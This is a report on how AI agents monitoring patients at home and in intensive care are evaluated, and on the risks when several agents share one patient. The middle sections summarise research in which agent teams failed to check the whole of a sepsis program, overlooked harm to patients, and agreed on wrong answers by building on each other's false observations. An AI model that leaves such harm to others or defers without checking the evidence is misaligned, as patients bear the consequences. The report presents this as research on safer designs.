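The difference was small across all four levels. Sentinel matched the other graders' shared answer 75.5% of the time, and the six clinicians together matched it 71.7% of the time. Two of the physicians scored higher than Sentinel. Sentinel rated 18.9% of readings too high, compared with about 16% for the clinicians. These results support the more modest claim that Sentinel agrees with clinicians about as often as another clinician would, and rarely disagrees when two of them judge a reading to be an emergency.

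The clinicians' task was also somewhat artificial. They reviewed a prepared summary with charts, diagnoses, hospital stays, a year of notes and recent calls. They had unlimited time, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds per reading. A nurse on duty might look further into the record, or phone the patient to ask for a repeat measurement.

Leaving out the 33 readings without a majority probably made the test easier, since clinicians disagreed most on those. The researchers also scored Sentinel on all 500 readings, taking the most severe of the three grades as the right answer. Its sensitivity for readings that needed action then fell from 88.5% to 80.0%, while its specificity rose to 92.0%.

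Some of Sentinel's apparent false alarms may have been real problems that the graders overlooked. Sentinel rated 105 readings as more severe than most graders did, and two physicians re-examined the 17 with the widest gaps. After discussion, they rated 11 at least as severe as Sentinel had and placed the other six between Sentinel's rating and the majority's. The majority had dismissed nine of the 17 as not an issue, and both physicians disagreed every time.

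However, the physicians could see the agent's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and they reviewed only cases in which Sentinel had been more cautious than the majority. A fairer review would hide the agent's label and include the 38 readings that Sentinel rated lower than the majority did, where a mistake could leave a sick patient without a call. Even the 17 cases included a recurrent fault in which Sentinel escalated a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, because earlier readings had swung widely.

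All six graders are co-authors affiliated with AnsibleHealth, which also funded the study and supplied all the patients. The counts may still be right, but an outside group should repeat the test, preferably at several organisations. Kim and colleagues did not check whether accuracy differed by age, sex or race. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes one way to check for such differences. For a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct urgency of 60 scenarios. The researchers then ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance.

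### ICUGuardian: following a patient hour by hour

Sentinel judges each reading separately, with no memory of its earlier judgements. An agent that follows a patient for days also has to remember what it has already noticed and reported. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work among five sub-agents running on the language model Qwen3.5. One plans what to watch for, one keeps the patient's status up to date, and one decides when to raise an alert. The other two answer clinicians' questions and write a summary every 12 hours. All five share a memory, and a conventional program blocks repeat alerts about a problem unless it gets worse or returns.

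The researchers replayed parts of 100 past intensive care stays from three databases, one hour at a time, and hid everything recorded later. They looked for 442 events:

- 61 starts of a major treatment: drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis or blood products
- 175 deteriorations defined by several measurements together, such as sepsis or kidney injury
- 206 occasions when a single vital sign or laboratory value crossed a threshold

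An alert about a treatment counted if it came after the first evidence of need and before the treatment began. For the other two groups, the alert had to come within two hours of onset, so much of the test measured quick recognition rather than prediction.

The main comparison was with a single agent running on the same language model. This agent had the same access to records and most of the same tools, but it lacked the shared memory, the division of work and the program that blocks repeats.

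| Event | ICUGuardian: caught (alerts raised) | Single agent: caught (alerts raised) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a major treatment | 78.7% (271) | 41.0% (876) |
| Deterioration across several measurements | 71.4% (319) | 13.1% (227) |
| One value crossing a threshold | 97.6% (234) | 78.2% (1,177) |

ICUGuardian also beat single agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GPT-5.5 agent, for example, caught 54.1% of the treatment starts. But these results don't prove that five agents are better than one, because ICUGuardian differed from the single agents in several ways. Removing its planning, its status updates or its blocking of repeats made the results worse, so a single agent with a good memory and a filter for repeats might close much of the gap.

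Simple rules caught 84.6% of events in which a patient deteriorated across several measurements, more than ICUGuardian did. But they raised 45 alerts for each event they caught, compared with 2.6 for ICUGuardian. When the rules had to wait 12 hours before repeating an alert, they caught 69.7% of the events and raised 5.9 alerts for each one.

ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatment starts. In seven of these cases, it had recorded the abnormality but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment. For example, it detected one patient's clotting problem but did not predict a plasma transfusion because the record mentioned no active bleeding. In another case, the program that blocks repeat alerts suppressed one that should have gone out.

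False alarms were a larger problem. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72%) matched no eligible treatment start. For 128 of those, the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay. A relevant measurement was abnormal at the time of 83 of the 128 alerts, so a clinician might still have wanted to know, but the other 45 had neither a treatment nor an abnormal measurement behind them. The researchers had chosen stays with many events, so a larger share of alerts would probably be false in an ordinary intensive care unit, where fewer patients are about to need these treatments.

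For each of 46 ICUGuardian alerts, three intensive care physicians reviewed the time of the alert and the time treatment actually started, without knowing which was which. They judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate, and the alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment. This suggests that ICUGuardian could give useful warning. However, the physicians reviewed only alerts that had a corresponding treatment.

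The physicians also asked ICUGuardian 207 questions of their own and flagged a possible safety concern in 2.4% of its answers, compared with 8.2% of the single agent's. On a separate set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8, used as an automated grader, found serious faults such as invented facts or unsafe advice in 7.4% of ICUGuardian's answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a replay cannot show how acting on an earlier alert would have changed a patient's course.

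### Hippocratic AI: agents that phone patients

Some monitoring depends on conversation, because no sensor can detect that a patient feels breathless or has stopped taking a pill. Hippocratic AI, a US company, makes voice agents that phone patients about topics such as follow-up care and home blood pressure monitoring. Its system, Polaris, combines a main conversation model with more than 30 specialised models for tasks such as checking medicines, laboratory values and whether a human is needed.

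In the company's validation study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated more than 307,000 calls. The clinician on each call flagged anything that seemed wrong. Nurses working for the company then decided whether the flag was valid and how serious the error was, and physicians settled the complex cases. The share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% before the first version of Polaris to 99.38% for the third.

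The company's later paper, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), reports 99.90% accuracy for Polaris 4 and classifies all the remaining errors as harmless. By then the company was also drawing on live patient calls, using automated graders to score every call and reviewing transcripts and incident reports.

This is far more testing than is usual in the field, but the counting method probably overstates accuracy. In the validation study, reviewers examined only the errors that the first clinician flagged, so any error that clinician missed would count as correct advice. The harm ratings were judgements about what the advice might have caused, because test calls have no patient outcomes.

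The choice of denominator also matters. The Polaris 4 figure covers all connected calls, and many of those may have offered little chance of a clinical error. For example, a patient who hangs up after the greeting is unlikely to receive bad medical advice. In one campaign to deliver normal mammogram results, the agent connected with 5,019 patients but completed conversations with only 2,734.

An agent can have a very low error rate across all calls and still miss a much larger share of the calls that need a human. Mukherjee and colleagues report escalation errors at a rate of 0.07%. In August 2025, the agent escalated 0.77% of connected calls to a human, either immediately or for review within 24 hours. If both figures are shares of connected calls, every error was a missed escalation and every escalation was necessary, then the agent missed about one in 12 of the calls that needed a human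 (0.07 out of 0.84). The real share could be higher or lower. A hospital needs to know the agent's sensitivity, which is the share of calls needing a human that it escalates, and this can't be calculated from the error rate across all calls alone.

The company's publications also report different rates of correct advice for Polaris 1.0, with 96.79% in the validation study and 93.23% in the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper reports that human clinicians gave correct advice only 81.16% of the time, with potential for minor harm in 4.12%. Such a low score for trained professionals suggests that the grading was very strict or the conditions were unlike their normal work.

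The company compared Polaris with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that is now well out of date. GPT-4o made errors in 18.0% of tests on laboratory values and vital signs, compared with 1.5% for the main Polaris model alone and 0.01% for the full system. The drop from 1.5% to 0.01% is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o, because it suggests that the extra models catch most of the main model's mistakes. Mishearing is harder to fix. The system still had a 7.3% error rate in recognising medical speech, although it can ask the patient to clarify. If it mishears a weight of 72 kg as 62 kg, its clinical reasoning will start from the wrong number, even if the reasoning itself is sound.

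Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports more than 725,000 test calls by over 7,500 clinicians. An independent audit of a random sample of real calls, including those that nobody flagged, would add more confidence than another 100,000 test calls run by the company.

### Newer models, but few tests in real care

Stronger language models have appeared since these tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). All three are newer than the models behind Sentinel and ICUGuardian. An agent built on one of them might well make fewer mistakes, but repeating the Sentinel test might not show this. Any two clinicians in that test agreed on only about 60% of readings, so even an agent with perfect judgement would often disagree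 with the majority and lose marks.

Better evidence would come from prospective studies, in which researchers decide what to measure and then follow patients as the system works, but these are rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. Nineteen of those 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, or 0.4% of the total. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

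That review covers language models of every kind. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) covers only agents and grades the evidence for 29 systems, including some for billing, scheduling and research. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine had only early evidence, such as benchmarks, simulations or a vendor's observations. None reached the two higher grades, which require a prospective study of the effect on care or a trial with outcomes that matter to patients. The search ended in October 2025, before the Sentinel and ICUGuardian papers, but neither would have qualified for the higher grades.

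Evidence from after release is also scarce. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, which includes a literature search up to August 2026, reports that earlier reviews consistently found a lack of assessment of patient-facing chatbots once they were in use.

### From accurate alerts to healthier patients

An agent with high sensitivity can still produce a small benefit, because an accurate alert helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment than she would otherwise have received. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a clinic's heart failure patients will get worse next month, and an agent with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If nurses would have spotted 70 of those 90 anyway, the agent has identified 20 patients who would have been missed. If staff reach 15 of those 20 in time and treatment keeps five of them out of hospital,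 the agent has prevented five admissions.

False alarms can reduce the benefit further. A needless phone call does little harm, but a needless increase in a diuretic can dehydrate a patient or damage her kidneys. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the types of follow-up Sentinel proposed were appropriate.

Kim and colleagues present Sentinel as a cheaper way to provide the kind of monitoring that reduced deaths in TIM-HF2, where physicians could change treatment at any hour. Sentinel might replace some of the work of reviewing readings, but its test did not include acting on them. The researchers acknowledge that the effect on hospital stays and deaths is still unknown.

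Evidence from agents in live use has a similar gap. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, in a kidney care programme with 5,590 older adults, a welcome call from Hippocratic AI's agent raised the share of completed calls from 46.2% to 62.4%. More completed calls should produce more usable blood pressure readings, but they don't show that anyone's blood pressure or kidney function improved.

Kim and colleagues plan to follow patients monitored by Sentinel, with and without its recommendations, and compare their hospital stays and deaths with those of past patients. This would be an advance on grading old readings, but past patients make a weak comparison group because drugs, staffing and the mix of patients change over time. A stronger design would randomise patients to the same monitoring service with or without the agent, and record how quickly staff changed treatment and how many patients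 went into hospital or died.

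## What goes wrong when several agents share one patient?

Several agents can each do their own job well and still endanger a patient together, because a decision that looks safe to one agent may be unsafe given information that only another has. In experiments, teams of agents have also skipped checks that a single agent would have made, and have agreed on wrong answers. Dividing the work helps mainly when the tasks don't affect one another. Most of the evidence comes from software projects, exam questions and clerical tasks, and none of the experiments below gave separate agents the same patient to monitor at home.

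### Three reasonable decisions and one dangerous result

The hypothetical 74-year-old with heart failure came home from hospital taking 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug makes her kidneys release more sodium and water but hold on to potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Her last blood test showed potassium of 4.8 mmol/L and adequate kidney function.

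On Monday the medication agent proposes raising a patient's dose to 50 mg, and her physician signs the order. On Tuesday the diet agent, whose task is to lower her sodium intake, suggests a salt substitute that contains potassium chloride. On Saturday she tells the recovery agent that her legs feel weak.

| Agent | What it knows | What it does | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Potassium 4.8, adequate kidney function, room to raise the dose | Drafts an increase to 50 mg | She is about to change her salt |
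| Diet | She salts most of her meals | Suggests the salt substitute | She takes spironolactone |
| Recovery | Good weight, blood pressure and oxygen readings; weak legs | Puts the weakness down to convalescence | The new dose and the new salt |

The dose increase follows Pfizer's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Aldactone, a brand of spironolactone, which allows 50 mg in heart failure patients who tolerate 25 mg. The diet advice is also well supported. *Potassium-enriched salt for patients with hypertension*, an Australian position statement by Xu, Land and colleagues (2025), recommends that people with high blood pressure who add salt to food switch to a mixture of about 75% sodium chloride and 25% potassium chloride. Across trials, such substitutes lowered systolic pressure by about 4.6 mmHg and deaths by 11%.

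But the Australian recommendation excludes anyone at risk of high potassium, including people who take a potassium-sparing diuretic such as spironolactone. Pfizer's warning about spironolactone lists salt substitutes among the things that raise this risk, along with poor kidney function and two groups of common heart failure drugs, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers. Either the medication agent or the diet agent could have prevented the problem if it had had information about what the other was doing.

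Her home scale, blood pressure cuff and oxygen meter don't measure potassium, so they won't detect the problem. Her readings may improve, since spironolactone removes fluid and both changes tend to lower blood pressure. Symptoms are unreliable too. According to *Hyperkalemia from Dietary Supplements*, high potassium can cause general weakness but usually causes no symptoms. Her legs might be weak because she is still recovering, and only a blood test could show whether her potassium is high.

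Pfizer recommends that test within a week of a dose change. The 2022 US heart failure guideline, summarised in *How to Optimize Goal-Directed Medical Therapy (GDMT) in Patients with Heart Failure*, adds tests at one month and then every six months. A timely test would probably catch the problem, but clinicians seem to follow the monitoring guidelines infrequently (Michos, Ambrosy and Fonarow, 2026, *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists*).

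It is hard to say how far her potassium would rise. Potassium makes up about 52% of potassium chloride by weight, so replacing 5 g of ordinary salt a day with the 25% mixture would add about 0.65 g of potassium, and a 50% mixture would add about 1.3 g. The average intake worldwide is about 2.25 g a day. Healthy kidneys can get rid of the extra, but she takes a drug that makes hers retain potassium.

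High potassium is common in patients like her even without a salt substitute. *Frequency of hyperkalemia during optimization of guideline-directed medical therapy* followed 500 outpatients with weakened hearts for an average of 11 months. By the end, 97% were taking spironolactone. Potassium rose above 5.5 mmol/L in 13% of patients and above 6.0, the level at which life-threatening rhythms become a concern, in 4%. The salt substitute trials offer little reassurance because nearly all excluded people at risk. One that included patients with kidney disease found more high potassium readings but no clinical harm. The combination is therefore a risk clinicians should avoid, though many patients would be unharmed.

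### Five types of failure

The example contains five types of failure, some of which depend on how the hospital has set up the agents:

- Missing shared information: the diet agent doesn't know about the spironolactone, and the medication agent doesn't know about the salt.
- Conflicting goals: a higher dose counts as progress for one agent and less sodium counts as progress for another, but both changes use up the same safety margin for potassium.
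- An early error passed on as fact: once the recovery agent has written "weakness due to convalescence" in the record, the other agents may treat a guess as a finding.
- Assuming that another agent has checked: the medication agent leaves symptoms to the recovery agent, which leaves blood tests to the medication agent.
- The same mistake made by all: if the three agents run on one language model that tends to overlook salt substitutes, none of them is likely to ask about salt.

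Human teams also fail in these ways. *Hyperkalemia Caused by Potassium-Enriched Salt in a Hospitalized Patient* (Kusunoki, Fujihara and colleagues, 2025) describes an 88-year-old man with kidney disease who was hospitalized for a bone infection. His family brought in a potassium-enriched salt to make his meals taste better, and he didn't know what it contained. His potassium reached 7.5 mmol/L without any symptoms. Treatment brought it back to normal, but the case shows how a risk can build up even with many clinicians present when the relevant fact is not in the record.

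A shared record is the obvious remedy for missing information, and it may partly explain why ICUGuardian's five agents beat a single agent in the test by Yang and colleagues. To help the 74-year-old, the record would have to include food products as well as prescriptions, and an agent would have to act on what it found. Agents in teams do not always do so, even when they have evidence of harm.

### When no agent checks the whole

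*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. In the job closest to medicine, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases.

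The researchers set two goals that no program could meet at the same time. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case meant a death. Catching 95% of the cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to about $1,445. Staying within budget allows only 14 treatments, which catch half of the cases at best. The experiment therefore measured how far the agents would favour patients over the budget.

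In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part. All nine ran on the same model and could see the shared files but couldn't message one another. The researchers tried five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But better models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A hospital can't predict from a model's performance alone how a team of agents using it will behave.

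Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in the teams running on Mythos Preview. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job even after seeing harm they would have dealt with if working alone. This is sensible for an agent with a narrow assignment, since rewriting other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm.

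Across the five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to about 4 points, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap. Most of the drop came when they adjusted for whether any agent had tried a fix. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the behaviours explain the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. On the news recommender, the same analysis accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

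### Which remedies worked

The researchers then changed how the teams were organised. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team. The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The safety document set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work.

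| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |
| Team with group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| Team with safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Team with both document and lead | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |

The combination of lead and document was the most reliable. Its gain of 84 points with Mythos Preview means the original team caught no more than about 16% of cases. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it probably made each coder more cautious within its own part.

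Several remedies that a hospital might try first did not reliably close the gap. These included telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole, requiring agents to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The lead may have worked better because one named coder had both the duty to check the finished program and the power to change it. When all eight coders had both, each could still leave the job to the others.

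Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made ethically dubious requests. With Opus 4.1, the teams scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent. With Opus 4.7 they scored somewhat worse in places, and the other models had smaller gaps. An independent ethics lead helped there too. Only one of the proposals the paper describes concerned health care, and it was about managing a hospital's costs. Even the sepsis job was software development, and no agent in the study looked after a patient. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work, so the remedies need testing on other companies' models.

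Still, the findings suggest a clear arrangement for the 74-year-old. Her team would need a short document stating, for example, that no agent may recommend a potassium product to a patient on spironolactone, and that a dose change isn't finished until the potassium result is back. It would also need a lead, either an agent or a person, to check her care as a whole, with authority to block the salt advice or hold the new dose. If her three agents come from three vendors, the hospital will have to secure that authority itself, because a lead can't correct an agent it can't access. An agent might serve as lead if it proves reliable enough, but that would leave open which people or companies are legally responsible for its mistakes.

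### When agents agree on a wrong answer

In some medical systems, agents discuss a case until they agree, which is meant to prevent mistakes. One agent might play a radiologist and another a surgeon, while a third summarises the discussion and gives the final answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six such systems on medical questions, about half of which came with images. They used a language model to look for ten types of failure in 14,400 cases.

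Discussion between agents did not reliably make the answers more accurate. Some combinations of system and model beat the same model working alone, but many did worse, especially when the model was already strong.

Errors often began with a false observation. In 17% of cases, an agent stated something that the text or image did not support, and later agents tended to build on the statement without going back to the source. In one case, an agent that had initially chosen the right answer mistook the label in a photograph of a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation. The other agents accepted the false description, and the group ended up agreeing unanimously on the wrong answer.

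The recovery agent's note about the 74-year-old could spread in the same way. If it reads "weakness due to convalescence", the medication agent may treat her symptoms as explained and see no reason to bring the blood test forward. It would be safer to record her words ("my legs feel weak"), when she said them, and that the cause is unconfirmed.

In 29% of cases, the agents that wrote the final answers also accepted a claim because of the speaker's assigned role, without checking it against the evidence. For example, when agents disagreed about a pelvic scan, the summarising agent sided with the one labelled "Radiology", although two other specialists had kept to a different answer. But in 43% of cases, an agent failed to use the specialist knowledge its role called for, and one system assigned a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to a microscope slide that needed a pathologist. The 74-year-old's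 team has a similar gap, because none of her three agents has potassium as its main task.

Agents' agreement on an answer can also hide conflicts in their reasoning. In one cancer case, three agents chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging the disease, and the summarising agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. A correct minority view lost to an incorrect majority in about 5% of all cases.

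Two of the more striking results need careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues found that agents repeated their initial views in 98% of cases, but repetition does no harm when the initial view is right. They also found that reliance on roles rose from 35% in the first round of summarising to 69% by the third. Cases that reach a third round are probably the ones on which the agents disagree most, so the extra rounds may not have caused the increase.

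The rates as a whole are probably somewhat high, because physicians who checked 200 of the failures flagged by the auditing model rejected 48, or about one in four. The study also used benchmark questions with fixed answers, and no agent followed a patient over time or received new test results. It shows how agreement can go wrong in medical reasoning, but not how often this would happen in home monitoring.

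Agreement between agents is even weaker evidence when they share one language model. Suppose three agents each have a 10% chance of overlooking the salt substitute. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it in only 1 of 1,000 cases. If they share the same blind spot, they may all overlook it in 100 of 1,000, and the second and third agents add nothing. Most real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Every team in the studies by Zhu and by Srinivasan ran on a single model, so neither study measured how much mixing models would help. Mixing models would also not make up for missing information, because even the best model can't account for a drug that isn't in its input.

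### When dividing the work helps

The strongest results in favour of dividing work among agents come from Mount Sinai, a New York health system. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator passed each task to a separate worker that had only the tool it needed.

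| | Orchestrated agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with 5 tasks, all models | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| Correct with 80 tasks, all models | 65.3% | 16.6% |
| Correct with 5 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 96% |
| Correct with 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini | 91.4% | 33.9% |

This is probably because each worker saw only the text relevant to its own task, while the single agent had to sort through the text for every task at once. Dividing the work also reduced the computing needed. With 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini as a single agent processed 3.9 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 60,000 for the orchestrated version. The orchestrated version took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but little more than a third as long on 80.

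The four models were already small or old when the study appeared, and newer ones may handle larger batches. On two of the models, several of the largest single-agent batches ended without a usable answer, which makes those models harder to compare. Dividing the work did not make weak models safe, since the orchestrated agents still got about a third of the answers wrong with 80 tasks.

The main limitation for patient monitoring is that the tasks were unrelated, so the workers didn't need to share information and separating them did no harm. In the potassium example, the same separation would hide the spironolactone from the diet agent. One patient with three agents is also not comparable to a batch of 80 tasks. At the smallest batch size, the best model did equally well with or without separate workers, although years of medical notes might overload a single agent much as a large batch does.

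In Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, Omar makes a different argument for orchestration, that it logs every step and so lets staff trace an error. This is an advantage, but a single agent can keep a log too. The researchers who tested Sentinel, for example, could count every lookup it made. A log divided among three vendors may be harder to follow than one agent's complete record.

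Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, reports that single agents made things up in 8 to 15% of outputs, and that having agents check one another while also looking up reference material brought this close to zero. The tests used artificial or specially selected cases and combined the two changes, so the checking may account for only part of the improvement. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested dividing the work among agents with and without instructions based on clinical guidelines, using written cases of headache with possible warning signs of serious disease. Dividing the work helped reliably only when the agents had those instructions. Smaller models gained the most, which suggests that the structure partly makes up for a model's weaknesses.

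Dividing work among agents can use many more tokens and achieve little. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a benchmark in which more elaborate clinical agents improved accuracy by 0.5 to 8.9%, which was not statistically significant, while using 10 to 100 times as many tokens. Mount Sinai's saving came from a different comparison, in which the single agent had to handle up to 80 unrelated tasks at once and dividing them removed that burden. When there is only one case to solve, extra agents mostly add text to read and write.

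A hospital could therefore divide the 74-year-old's care by which tasks affect one another. Separate workers could fetch her laboratory results, calculate a dose or arrange transport to the clinic, because these tasks need little knowledge of the rest of her care. Decisions about her medicines, salt intake and new symptoms affect one another, so they should go through a single agent or clinician who can see all three.

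## How many alerts can clinical staff handle?

Clinical staff can handle far fewer alerts than monitoring agents can produce. Each alert takes a few minutes to check, and if most are false, staff begin to delay or dismiss them, including the true ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. Health services can reduce the number of alerts in several ways, but each can cause staff to miss some patients who need help. An agent that is usually right creates the opposite problem, automation bias, in which staff accept its output without checking it enough.

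### How often staff override alerts

Many of the available measurements concern alerts in the electronic health record, such as drug warnings, which clinicians can accept or override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care users overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug interaction warnings of 49 to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

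Clinicians who override an alert may still act on it. In the blood pressure study, 88% of the overrides came with a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, although choosing a plan from a list doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. In the painkiller data, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about patients who had taken such a drug before but only 4% of the rest, probably because the first group had already tolerated the drug. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore advises managers to track response times, reasons for overriding and later harm alongside the override rate.

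A new system at one large academic medical centre produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant.

False alerts waste time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding them can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook warnings that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overriding than those who received fewer than 10. This does not establish 20 alerts as a safety limit, because the nurses assessed themselves at a single point in time and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients.

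### The arithmetic of false alerts

In a sample where 22% of readings needed action within a day, 64% of Sentinel's alerts were true. Suppose a clinic with healthier patients uses the same agent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 2% of its readings need action. The table shows how many alerts staff would receive from 10,000 readings and how long checking them would take at five minutes each.

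| | 22% need action | 2% need action |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,970 | 177 |
| False alerts | 1,113 | 1,404 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 64% | 11% |
| Staff time | 257 hours | 132 hours |

The healthier patients produce about half as many alerts, but staff spend 117 of the 132 hours on false ones.

The 11% figure is probably too pessimistic, because specificity would probably be higher in healthier patients. Kim and colleagues' counts imply that 43 of Sentinel's 52 false alarms were for readings that clinicians wanted to review within 14 days, and only nine were for readings they considered not an issue. The false alarm rate was therefore about 36% for borderline readings and 4% for plainly harmless ones, and healthier patients should have more plainly harmless readings. If all 9,800 harmless readings in the example were plainly harmless, Sentinel would raise about 360 false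 alerts instead of 1,404, and 33% of its alerts would be true. This estimate depends on just nine readings, but it gives a plausible range of 11 to 33%.

Adding agents increases the load. Suppose three agents each check 10,000 patients once a day, and each raises a false alert for about 5% of them. If alerts about the same patient aren't merged and each takes five minutes to clear, staff need 125 hours a day to clear the 1,500 false alerts. That is nearly 16 eight-hour shifts without a break, every day of the week, or about 22 full-time nurses before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Staff also have to handle the true alerts, and five minutes is optimistic if the nurse has to phone the patient and wait for a second reading.

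These assumptions are not extreme. Kim and colleagues report that over six months, the average patient in Tele-HF, the trial with daily automated calls, set off 35 alerts that required staff to make contact. That is about one every five days, while the three hypothetical agents raise roughly one false alert per patient per week.

If time were the only limit, a nurse could clear 96 five-minute alerts in a shift. At 20 alerts per shift, the same 1,500 alerts would need 75 nurses a day. The right number of alerts per nurse in a monitoring centre is probably between 20 and 96, since the nurses in the UK study also had wards to run, and a nurse who handles alerts all day still needs time to treat patients. Ajagbe reports that planners consistently underestimate the staff needed for virtual wards, which provide hospital-level care at home, and that hospitals often add monitoring to workloads that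 are already full.

### Ways to reduce alerts, and what they may miss

Comparing each reading with the patient's own recent values, or personal baseline, can reduce alerts. In the Sentinel test, a system that did this flagged 9% of the 500 readings, while fixed limits flagged 56%. But the baseline system missed 82% of the readings that needed action, because it treated long-standing abnormal values as normal.

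A moving baseline also adapts to slow deterioration. If the 74-year-old with heart failure gains 0.2 kg a day for a month, she ends up 6 kg heavier, but her 30-day average rises too. With a steady gain, each new weight is only about 1.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely her readings vary) above that average. A system that alerts at two standard deviations might catch the start of the gain, but after a month it would treat the gain as normal. A clinician can prevent this by setting a fixed target weight.

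Grouping puts all the alerts about one patient into a single item for one nurse. How much this reduces the number of items depends on how often the agents flag the same patients. If the 1,500 false alerts all concerned the same 500 patients, nurses would open 500 items instead of 1,500. If the alerts were spread across patients at random, they would concern about 1,426 people, and grouping would reduce the number of items by only 5%. Real agents probably overlap a good deal, since one faulty scale can set off several of them. Grouping can also reveal a pattern, such as the 74-year-old's weak legs together with her new spironolactone dose and her new salt. But a nurse may read the first alert, find it trivial and close the group without seeing a serious one. If the software waits to collect several alerts before it shows them, urgent alerts also arrive late.

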